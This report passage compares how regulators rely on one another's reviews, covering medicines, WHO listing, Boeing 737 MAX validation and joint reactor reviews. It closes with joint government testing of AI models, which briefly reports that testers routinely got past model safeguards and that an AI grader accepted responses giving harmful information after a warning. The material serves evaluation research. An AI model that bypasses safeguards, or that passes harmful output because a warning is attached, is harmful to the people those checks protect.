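AstraZeneca also extended its requested deadline for decisions from six months to eight during the trial. Nine regulators met the longer deadline, but only six would have met the original one.

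A more basic problem is that AstraZeneca ran the trial, chose the drug and the countries, and supplied the usual review times used to measure success. The trial had no control group. The company chose countries partly because their reviews tended to be long, which left more time to save. Regulators that expected to decide quickly may also have been more willing to join.

The six regulators that did not join are the closest thing to a comparison group, and they saved more time than those that did. Oman approved the drug in a week and the United Arab Emirates in a week and a half. The trial can't separate two possible explanations. Some of these regulators may already have had fast routes for drugs that EMA had approved, in which case the usual times in the table are misleading. Or EMA's report may account for most of the time saved, with the meetings, platform and agreed timetable adding little.

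It does show that regulators with very different systems will use another body's finished report when they receive it promptly. But seven approvals came without any questions, which suggests that much of this reliance was close to recognition in practice. If EMA had made a mistake, most of these countries would probably have repeated it.

### The UK's recognition route

Britain has a permanent version of this arrangement. In January 2024 the MHRA opened its International Recognition Procedure to products that one of several trusted regulators has already approved. Those regulators include the FDA, the EMA and the national agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. The company sends the MHRA its dossier and the other regulator's assessment report.

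The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days in straightforward cases and 110 days in more complicated ones. The 60-day track excludes products that raise newer questions, such as gene therapies and first-of-their-kind drugs. Although the procedure's name refers to recognition, the MHRA still makes its own targeted assessment and can refuse the product, so this is strictly speaking reliance rather than recognition.

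Strict recognition does exist for some medical devices. Under an agreement with Australia, the UK accepts without further review certain certificates that the Australian regulator issues to Australian manufacturers, according to the *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators.

The British exclusions follow the same logic as the EMA's use of a single assessment team for simple copies of known drugs. Applied to AI, it would put nearly every frontier model on the slower track.

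### What makes a reference regulator trustworthy

For years WHO decided which regulators' assessments to rely on largely by membership. It called a regulator "stringent" if that regulator had belonged to the International Council for Harmonisation, or had certain formal ties to it, before 23 October 2015. The list included the United States, the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Canada and Australia. Regulators could not earn this status by doing good work, and they did not have to show that their work was still good to keep it.

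WHO is replacing that category with WHO-Listed Authorities, which have to pass an evaluation. Toh, Lim and colleagues (2026), who all work at Singapore's regulator, describe its evaluation in *From benchmarking to global leadership*. WHO first examined whether the agency had the right laws, staff and procedures. Seventeen assessors from other national regulators checked 251 indicators over ten days in 2021. Singapore supplied nearly 1,000 documents, and about 50 of its staff spent some 11,000 hours preparing.

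WHO then tested how the system performed. Assessors followed Singapore's inspectors on a clinical trial inspection and visited two hospitals to see how the agency monitored side effects. Experts also reviewed the agency's reports on two applications for marketing approval and two for clinical trials. WHO listed Singapore in October 2023 and later did a further review of how the agency monitors products on the market.

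WHO's evaluation is a much better basis for trust than membership of a group. WHO can also list a regulator for some functions and not others, since a regulator might be reliable at inspecting factories but weak at judging clinical trials. But two approval files are a small sample, and WHO's experts chose them from lists that Singapore drew up. The evaluation also mainly covers how a regulator works, which is easier to check than whether its past decisions were right.

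By the end of 2025, WHO had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries, including those of Indonesia, Australia, Canada, Japan and the UK, which it added that year. In July 2026 it published its first interim list for medical devices, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026).

A good regulator must also be willing to share its assessments. EMA publishes detailed reports on the medicines it reviews, which helps explain why so many countries use its assessments. Companies surveyed by Colmagne Poulard and colleagues reported that 26 of 70 countries relied on EMA for new medicines. The FDA, by contrast, was not among the eight authorities that shared reports through WHO's sister procedure in November 2025. Its new disclosure programme could make its reviews easier for other regulators to use.

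WHO now wants to rely more on trusted regulators. WHO's *PQT pathways for products approved by WLAs ML3 ML4 NRAs* (2025) provides for partial or full reliance on their work during prequalification. This would save WHO effort at a time when it has lost staff, but it adds a step between the original assessment and the countries that rely on it. A country might believe that it has WHO's judgment as well as a national regulator's, when WHO has mostly adopted the regulator's. WHO's 2016 procedure avoids part of this problem by excluding medicines that WHO prequalified based on another regulator's approval, because WHO has no full reports of its own to share.

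### Whether regulators still trust the FDA as before

A reference regulator can change after others have decided to trust it. The FDA announced its disclosure programme on 17 November 2026, in the same week that the Trump administration withdrew its nominee to lead the agency, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In another week, the FDA announced partnerships with two foreign regulators, and RAPS reported that the agency had reversed two notable decisions made under former senior officials. Such reversals can be healthy corrections, but a country that had relied on one of those decisions would have to find out about the reversal and reconsider its own decision.

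It is unclear whether any regulator changed how much it relies on the FDA in 2025 or 2026. A formal change, such as removing the FDA from a list of reference regulators, would be easy to see. But a regulator's reviewers could also begin rereading the trial data behind American approvals without announcing it, and outsiders might notice only that these drugs were taking longer to review and drawing more questions.

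## The Boeing 737 MAX: when the regulator others relied on was wrong

Aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and so repeated its failure to catch a dangerous flaw in the flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### How validation works

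A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the authority in the manufacturer's home country. Other authorities then validate that approval. *Canadian aircraft decertification* (Faust, 2026) explains that they accept most of the home authority's work but can ask for more data. The United States and the European Union have a bilateral agreement and technical procedures that govern what the second authority examines. Validation is therefore a form of reliance with selective checks, much like the use of WHO's reports on medicines.

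Boeing applied to the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of the first MAX model in June 2012, and both agencies approved it in March 2017. Although the two reviews covered the same period, EASA did not examine the whole design. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the main novelties that others had pointed out to it, new difficulties in showing compliance, and differences between European and American rules. It looked closely at the new engines, cockpit displays, wiring, cybersecurity and the handling of false airspeed readings, among other topics. The topics EASA lists do not include the software involved in the crashes.

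### The software and its safety analysis

That software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the aircraft's nose down by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift.

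MCAS took its readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents this sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of the MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as a "major" failure rather than the more serious "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed a less rigorous analysis. The company relied on pilots to correct the problem and assumed they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

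A panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities later found a questionable calculation in the safety analysis. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), describes a failure that Boeing rated as hazardous, which meant its probability was not allowed to exceed one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so a failure probability of one in ten thousand was low enough to meet the limit. The panel said this was not a standard industry approach, but a reviewer who saw only the final figure would have had no reason to object.

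### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

Most aviation authorities let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on the authority's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and it delegated more as the project went on. It at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the delegated work. These employees had to try to resolve questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA.

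The FAA therefore depended on what Boeing chose to show it, and the information about MCAS was poor:

- Boeing scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737.
- It did not update some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds.
- The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, while the details and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.
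- Even the summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the operating manual for pilots, so the FAA staff who assessed training did not fully understand the system.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is harsher. It accuses the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and of regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. It also blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of openness by Boeing's managers.

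Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee's staff reply that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the rules are defective. The international panel partly supports this view. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule for modified versions of older aircraft, but that the rule did not require them to analyse how all the changes interacted. A second regulator that checked only for compliance with that rule could have missed the danger too.

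### How EASA inherited the blind spot

EASA reports that nobody had adequately pointed out to it that MCAS was new or critical. It therefore had little reason to examine the system more closely. Boeing's engineers informed Boeing's delegated staff, who informed the FAA, and EASA chose its topics from the information that came through this chain.

Selective checks are much less effective when the second reviewer has to choose from a list that others drew up. Suppose the home authority misses ten flaws, and a foreign authority thoroughly examines a fifth of the design. If the foreign authority chooses that fifth at random, it will find two of the ten on average. If it examines only the items that the manufacturer and the home authority marked as important, it may find none, because the home authority is most likely to miss a flaw in something that nobody marked.

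EASA continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash, in Indonesia. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive, based on an analysis by Boeing, that told crews how to respond if a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down commands. EASA endorsed it the same day. The 737 MAX kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

### Grounding the aircraft and clearing it again

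After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other authorities grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so the next day, while the FAA was telling authorities abroad that it was reviewing Boeing's planned changes. EASA followed on 12 March because the two accidents looked alike.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
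| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

On 1 April 2019, EASA told the FAA that it would not let the 737 MAX return to service until it understood the accidents, had approved Boeing's changes, had finished its own design review and was satisfied with the pilots' training, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*.

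EASA extended its review from MCAS to the whole flight-control system and the functions connected to it. Its inspectors audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer, and its pilots tested failures in simulators and in flight. They found several problems besides the one that had caused the crashes:

| Finding | EASA's response |
|---|---|
| Damage to one bundle of wires could make the stabiliser move without a command | Boeing had to separate the wires |
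| The procedure for unreliable airspeed overloaded the crew | A simpler procedure, which lets pilots switch off a false stall warning |
| Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures affect certain high-precision approaches | A ban on those approaches in the MAX |
| Boeing could not justify its assumption that pilots notice an autopilot fault within half a second | A new minimum height for using the autopilot, based on one second |

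When EASA's pilots simulated failures, some of their results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods extended beyond MCAS. It also got Boeing to commit to making the angle-of-attack readings more reliable, first on a later model and then on aircraft already in service, and to studying how well the cockpit alarms work for crews.

EASA had missed two of these faults in the original validation, even though wiring and false airspeed readings were both among the topics it had chosen to review. Choosing its own topics was not enough. EASA also had to test failures itself and compare the results with what the manufacturer had written. For an AI model, this would mean running new tests as well as reading the developer's account of old ones.

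EASA's separate review added fairly little time. It cleared the MAX about ten weeks after the FAA, which had taken 20 months. According to EASA's announcement at the time, those ten weeks included a 28-day public consultation on the proposed conditions. The delay was short because EASA had worked alongside the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities throughout. But the total delay may have been longer than ten weeks, because EASA's demands could also have lengthened the FAA's review.

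It is harder to tell how much safer EASA made the aircraft. EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021), so the MAX is technically the same in Europe and America. EASA may have helped bring about those changes, but it can't take sole credit for them. Its clearest additions were limits on how airlines may use the aircraft.

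EASA's second review wasn't completely independent either. The pandemic restricted its access to Boeing's simulator, so for one type of failure it relied partly on tests by the other authorities.

Canada also set its own terms, including a procedure that lets pilots disable a false stall warning. China took about a year longer than the others. Its relations with the United States were poor at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of how long a separate technical review needs.

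### Validation since the crashes

Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, said the agency had become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved, under the arrangement in place since 2011. It would now take a more independent role, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Ky also told Travel Weekly, in *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*, that certification of the 777X, Boeing's next large aircraft, had raised questions about how the two agencies work together. Canada and other countries have also asked for more information instead of validating aircraft based on American certification alone, according to Fear of Landing's *Trump Threatens to Ground Canadian Aircraft Over Gulfstream Certification*.

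These authorities could already ask for more data before the crashes, so much of the change seems to be in how they use that power. In the United States, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also limits what the FAA may delegate. These rules should help foreign authorities too, since they still depend on what the FAA knows.

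### The Gulfstream dispute

Closer checks by a second authority can also delay an exporter's sales, and in 2026 such a delay led to a political confrontation. Canada had not certified the G500, G600, G700 or G800, business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. The FAA and EASA had certified the G800 in April 2025.

The documented safety concern was about the G700 and G800. Water in jet fuel can freeze and block the fuel system, and Gulfstream had not finished a full-scale test of how its design copes with this. The American, European and British authorities allowed it to finish the work later under temporary conditions, but Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, did not. One proposed safeguard was to drain water from the tanks every day. Faust reports that Transport Canada objected during EASA's public consultation that draining does not remove water dissolved in the fuel. The regulator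 wanted representative full-scale testing.

On 29 January 2026 President Trump declared that the United States was "decertifying" all Canadian-made aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstream jets, and threatened a 50% tariff. About 5,400 such aircraft were on the US register. However, the FAA holds the power to withdraw certificates, and the White House said a day later that Trump had not meant aircraft already in operation.

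Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification (Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026)). But Transport Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February and the other two models about a week later, while Gulfstream still had until the end of the year to satisfy the FAA on fuel icing, according to Newsday (2026). The public record doesn't show whether Transport Canada received new evidence or gave way to the threat.

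The approvals did not end the dispute. In August Trump claimed that Canada had blocked Gulfstream for ten years to protect its own manufacturer, Bombardier, and in September he threatened to stop Bombardier's American sales. BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026) reports that aviation experts rejected the claim of protectionism and attributed the delays to separate certification processes. By early October Trump had issued no formal order to carry out either threat, according to Boulton's *Trump Threatens Canadian Jets, Nothing Lands* (2026).

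A government that hosts the leading AI developers could put similar pressure on a foreign or international reviewer that refused to accept its approvals. Transport Canada made itself easier to attack by not explaining its position. Faust considers its technical objection credible but criticises the regulator for never publishing what evidence it needed or when it expected to decide. The fuel-icing concern also did not explain why the older G500 and G600 were still unapproved. This left outsiders with little means of telling whether Transport Canada was objecting on safety grounds or trying to protect Bombardier.

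## Joint reviews of nuclear reactor designs

EASA validated the 737 MAX largely on information from Boeing and the FAA. Some nuclear regulators, which review safety cases in the strict sense, cooperate more closely. They question a reactor's designer together before any of them has decided on the design.

Most of this work concerns small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories and sell in many countries without redesigning them. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in 2024 that this business model would fail unless regulators could use one another's work, according to the IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit*.

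### Review before a licence

Long before a company applies for a licence to build a reactor at a particular site, it can ask a regulator to look for serious problems in the design, while changes are still cheap. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this through a Generic Design Assessment of two or three steps. In the first step, which takes about a year, ONR and the environmental regulators agree the scope and schedule with the company. In the second, they judge whether the design is fundamentally adequate, and in the third they assess it in more detail.

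A good result in an early review does not guarantee a licence. The International Nuclear Regulators' Association, a group of national regulators, stresses that early assessment does not legally bind the later decision on construction, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear regulators to collaborate on SMRs*. An early review may also accept a plan where a licence would need proof. ONR expects designers to show that large or early releases of radioactive material are practically impossible. The IAEA's *Good practices for documenting regulatory reviews to facilitate the leveraging of information* reports that the designer of the BWRX-300 reactor had not fully shown this by the end of the second step, but that ONR found the proposed approach credible.

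### Why one design needs different evidence

Most countries wrote their nuclear rules for their own programmes, with little thought of matching anyone else's, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. The international standards grew out of those rules and are general enough to fit all of them, so two regulators can follow the same standard and still ask for different proof.

The IAEA's *Collaborative Reviews and Effective Leveraging* describes several sources of difference between regulators. One is that some prescribe particular solutions, while others set a goal and let the designer show how the reactor meets it. If a reactor has two shutdown systems, a prescriptive regulator might insist that they share no equipment, whereas a goal-setting one might allow some sharing if the designer proves that the systems are very unlikely to fail together.

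Countries also disagree about which hazards a plant must withstand, and some regulators review only the nuclear part of it while others review more. Electricity supplies differ too, so a motor built for North America's 60 hertz may run more slowly on Europe's 50.

A regulator can't waive a requirement set by law, but it may accept an alternative to its own guidance if the designer can justify it.

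### The US–Canadian reports

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) agreed in August 2019 to cooperate on new reactors. Each regulator may take the other's results into account, according to the CNSC's *Regulatory Cooperation Council work plan for small modular reactors*. Their first project was on the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy. In July 2020 X-energy submitted a paper on which construction codes should apply to the reactor's pressure vessel. The regulators published a 23-page joint report 13 months later, according to Nuclear News' *CNSC, NRC complete joint report on the Xe-100 SMR* (2021).

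The BWRX-300, from the company now called GE Vernova Hitachi, led to more extensive cooperation. Ontario Power Generation and the Tennessee Valley Authority both planned to build it, so both regulators expected licence applications for it. The regulators signed a charter for the joint work in September 2022.

The regulators wrote a work plan for each topic. The company supplied the technical information, and each regulator assessed it under its own rules. The regulators then issued a joint report with both shared and separate comments. This is parallel review, since neither regulator left any part of the topic to the other.

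One report covered the structure of the reactor building and containment vessel, which the company planned to make from steel plates filled with concrete, and another covered the overall safety strategy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the CNSC found the company's proposals generally consistent with Canadian rules, although some areas needed more work. The cooperation informed licensing, but only on selected topics. Both reports supported the CNSC's review of Ontario Power Generation's application for a construction licence, and NRC slides show that the CNSC also used the NRC's earlier assessments of the reactor's fuel in that review.

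The IAEA describes several practical problems that the regulators ran into. Companies did not always send both agencies the same documents at the same time. Staff were not always familiar with the other country's requirements, so the agencies held training sessions. Differences between the two countries' rules caused the most difficulty when a company proposed an unusual way of meeting them.

A survey of the agencies' staff and managers also concluded that joint reports should state a single position and reach clearer conclusions. That would help designers, but two regulators that each make their own judgments can do it only where they agree. The agencies planned to record how many hours the cooperation saved, but the IAEA gives no figure.

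The NRC and CNSC also did joint work that was not tied to one reactor, such as examining what evidence should qualify a type of coated-particle fuel that several companies want to use. This may be the most useful example for AI reviewers. Thirteen months is far too long to spend on one question about one model, but two reviewers could agree once on how to test whether models hide their abilities, and then use that method on many models.

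### What Britain reused

ONR joined the cooperation in March 2024, while doing its own assessment of the BWRX-300. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) says it used the other regulators' joint review of construction techniques and a detailed Canadian study of how reliably the reactor's different shutdown systems would work. The designer also presented its control systems to all three regulators together.

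ONR says this work significantly benefited its assessment. The length of the second step for three reactors gives some support to that claim:

| Design | Length of second step | Foreign assessments to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| BWRX-300 | 12 months | American and Canadian |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 16 months | Few, if any |
| Holtec SMR-300 | About 20 months, as planned | Few, because ONR was the first to judge the design formally |

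Three cases can't show that cooperation caused the difference, because the designs and the companies' preparation also differed. The BWRX-300 result has not led to a British licence, because the government's nuclear company chose another design for its first project. ONR has since scaled back its work on the reactor.

### The review of NUWARD

NUWARD is a small modular reactor that a subsidiary of the French power company EDF is developing. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the French, Finnish and Czech regulators reviewed it with the help of two technical institutes, according to ASN, STUK and SÚJB's *NUWARD SMR Joint Early Review* (2023). The review took place outside any licensing process and did not approve the design. The regulators wanted to find issues that could prevent a licence in the three countries, and to see where their rules and practices matched or differed.

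The regulators chose six topics, which Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuward SMR clears second review phase* lists:

- the general safety objectives
- the accidents and other conditions that the design must withstand
- cooling systems that work without pumps or other active equipment
- the plan for developing the computer codes used in the safety analysis
- the placing of two reactors in one plant
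- the method for estimating the probability of accidents

Each regulator applied its own national rules and international safety objectives. The IAEA has since published a model procedure inspired by this review and the US–Canadian work. In it, every regulator reads the company's documents and drafts questions. The regulator leading on the topic merges the lists and removes overlaps or conflicts. The company answers in writing before a technical meeting. The regulators then meet without the company, and each presents its position before they write a joint report.

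The Joint Early Review is also a parallel review, despite its name, because the regulators did not have to settle their differences. No licensing decision on NUWARD has yet shown how much of the work they would reuse.

Regulators from the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden joined the review for its second phase, which ended with a report in December 2025. That phase covered further topics and gave the new members practice in joint reviews. Belgium and Italy have joined a third phase, with conclusions due by the end of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *International safety assessments of Finnish, French SMRs*. The third phase covers the prevention of failures in the main components, the safety classification of equipment, and the loss of outside power.

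A similar European review of a Finnish reactor, the LDR-50, finished in July 2026. The regulators reached broadly similar conclusions, according to World Nuclear News' *International safety review of Finnish SMR design completed*. This is mildly encouraging, but they were giving non-binding feedback on an early concept, and regulators agree more easily when they don't have to decide whether to approve a design.

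None of these projects jointly examined a complete safety case. Working by topic lets specialists proceed at the same time and keeps one difficult question from holding up the rest. But the IAEA warns that topics can depend on one another in ways that become apparent only during the review.

### What the IAEA offers

The IAEA started its Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative in 2022. Under it, regulators have worked out how to share confidential information, review designs together and use one another's finished assessments. The IAEA uses "collaborative review" for what medicines regulators call parallel review, and "leveraging" for what they call reliance. In a "joint review", a single team assesses the design against common requirements and reaches a joint conclusion.

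In a collaborative review, each regulator still reviews every topic and must also coordinate with the others, so the IAEA expects "modest or even negative savings" in effort. The benefit is a second opinion. In a joint review, the regulators divide the topics among themselves, which should save much more effort when at least three take part. If three regulators each review six topics, they do 18 reviews in total. If each reviews two topics for the whole group, they do six, although each must still check the other four. However, a result based on common requirements may leave some questions under national law unresolved.

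The IAEA offers administrative support and project management for joint reviews. Rini (2023), in *Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative (NHSI)*, describes an international organisation acting as the secretariat while the regulators take responsibility for the review. The IAEA separately offers its own technical reviews of new designs, but only a national regulator can license a reactor. The agency therefore mainly convenes the regulators who assess designs. WHO does more assessment itself, although it has no regulatory power either. An international AI agency that approved models would go well beyond what the IAEA does for reactors.

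Some of the initiative's early goals were more ambitious. Rini's slides from October 2023 list international certification of selected designs as a long-term aim, along with unsolved problems such as who would pay, how long a review should last, and how to stop national regulators from repeating it. The International Nuclear Regulators' Association supports the initiative but insists that an international approach should not replace independent national reviews. Grossi now speaks of "a degree of regulatory convergence" and calls unison impossible.

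### Using a finished review

For reliance, the IAEA recommends that the second regulator take six steps:

1. Choose a regulator with relevant experience, preferably of the same design.
2. Compare the two countries' rules, licensing stages and versions of the design.
3. Work out how the differences affect the first regulator's conclusions.
4. Check that the review is clear, accurate, complete and up to date.
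5. Separate material that needs deeper review from material that needs little more work.
6. Document what it used and why this was enough for its own decision.

The second regulator also needs enough capable staff of its own to judge what it receives. Otherwise it can't take responsibility for the decision, and relying too heavily on others may weaken its staff's skills further.

The United Arab Emirates used this approach for a real licence. When its regulator reviewed the application to build the first two Barakah reactors, it drew on South Korea's review of the plant they were modelled on. The regulator divided the safety analysis into 223 evaluation reports and sorted them into two categories, much as in the fifth step. Its experts said this saved time because they needed to ask fewer questions. Translation from Korean, export controls and differences between the two countries' rules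 made the work harder.

Sorting material by importance works only if the second regulator judges importance for itself. Boeing underrated the seriousness of an unintended MCAS activation, and a regulator that accepted its rating might have decided that the system needed little further review.

If two regulators reach different conclusions, the IAEA wants them to find the cause and assess how much it matters for safety. They should investigate serious problems urgently. For lesser ones, they should look for a common solution and keep any design changes small, because operators can share lessons more easily when their reactors are the same. This is reasonable, though a flaw in a standard design affects every country that builds it.

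In August 2026, the IAEA published its toolkit for applying these methods. In it, the agency advises regulators to arrange their reports by topic rather than only by national requirement, cite international standards directly, and write in English where possible. AI reviewers could similarly arrange an assessment report around the claims in the safety case, so that a reviewer working under a different law can find the relevant analysis. The next stage of the initiative is a Global Framework for Advanced Reactor Reviews, according to ONR (2026).

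### The UK–US agreement

On 15 September 2025 ONR and the NRC signed a new agreement as part of the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy. They aim to finish design reviews within two years and site licensing within one. Each will lead on some parts of a review and accept the other's assessment after suitable checks. If one regulator has already assessed a design, the other will accept as much of that work as it can. This is closer to work-sharing and reliance than to mutual recognition, which is ONR's term for it, because each regulator still makes its own decision.

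The two-year target is hard to judge without knowing how thorough the review must be. ONR's assessment of the BWRX-300 met the target, running from January 2024 to December 2025, but it stopped after two steps. The three-step assessment of the Rolls-Royce reactor began in April 2022 and was still under way in January 2026.

By that January, the work done under the agreement was mostly preparatory. ONR was revising its procedures and planned to publish an update in April. X-energy had asked for an early review of one pilot topic, and ONR had met the American and Canadian regulators to plan it. In February the British government let the American company TerraPower enter its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor into the design assessment.

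Natrium could become the first real test, because the NRC has already reviewed an application to build one in Wyoming. The NRC shortened its schedule for that review from 26 months to 19 in July 2025, two months before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain the change. There is still no public example of either country approving a reactor faster because of the agreement.

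## Joint government testing of AI models

Governments have tested AI models together since 2024, but none of these tests could end in an approval or a refusal, whereas nuclear regulators that question a reactor's designer together can each refuse a licence later. The AI tests show how much results can differ when several competent teams test the same model, which matters to any reviewer who hopes to rely on another's work.

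### The US–UK tests of 2024

The American and British AI Safety Institutes tested two models together before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" in four areas. In the table, the figures in brackets are for the best older model the institutes tested for comparison.

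| Area | American tests of Claude | British tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly well below human experts on questions about laboratory research | Results not published |
| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level challenges (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Scored 57% at improving machine-learning models (48%) | Solved 66% of software engineering tasks (64%) |
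| Safeguards | Public methods got past them in most cases | Public and private methods routinely got past them |

Both institutes worked on all four areas, but with largely different tasks, so their joint testing was not quite parallel review or work-sharing. About two thirds of the British hacking challenges were private, which made them less likely to have been in the model's training data. The institutes published one technical report on each model, with the American and British results in separate sections and no joint verdict. They state in both reports that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether the model is safe to release.

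The new Claude solved one fewer hacking task than the best older model in the American tests (13 against 14) and one more in the British tests (five against four).

The two sets of tests differed more on o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. In the British tests, it only matched the best older model at apprentice level, at 46%, and did worse on easier tasks, solving 79% compared with 90%. A government that read only the American results would have concluded that o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, which the British results did not show. With so few tasks, chance could explain part of the difference.

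The score also depends on how the testers count successes. In these figures, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. o1's score in the American tests was 45% by this measure, but 35% when averaged over single attempts.

The institutes do not say how many days they had access to either model. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) call it only a "limited period". Staff first ran practice tasks, checked the results for faults in their set-up, and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran the full tests and reviewed the results. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published the report four weeks after it. They warn that users, who have more time, will probably get better performance from the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

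The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools, so the institutes built workarounds. A second reviewer who wanted to rely on such a report would first have to check whether the version tested was the same as the one released.

### Three institutes and one model

The American and British institutes used different tests, so their results can't show whether two teams would get the same score on the same test. An international network of AI safety institutes looked into this in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that anyone can download, on standard public benchmarks. Two of these were school mathematics problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Both were already easy for leading models,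 but the purpose was to compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's output and differences in how their software picked out the final answer. If the software cuts the model off before the last line of its reasoning, the grader marks a correct solution as wrong. Singapore's correction reduced the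 model's recorded error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of its apparent mistakes came from the testing.

The reading scores differed because the teams used different methods. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British team gave it basic instructions without examples, and the Singaporean team gave it basic instructions with four examples. Debugging can't remove such a difference, because each score is accurate for the instructions that team used. The network suggested that institutes agree on their methods, and perhaps register them, before testing.

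### Languages and graders

The same nine members took part in the network's next two exercises: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not listed as a participant in either.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

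An AI model graded every response, and people then checked the grades. The human and AI graders disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, a response began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require. The AI grader accepted this response, but the human grader rejected it.

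The correct grade can also depend on local law. One prompt treated T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as under copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A response that helps someone copy the poem may therefore fail the test in one country and pass in another.

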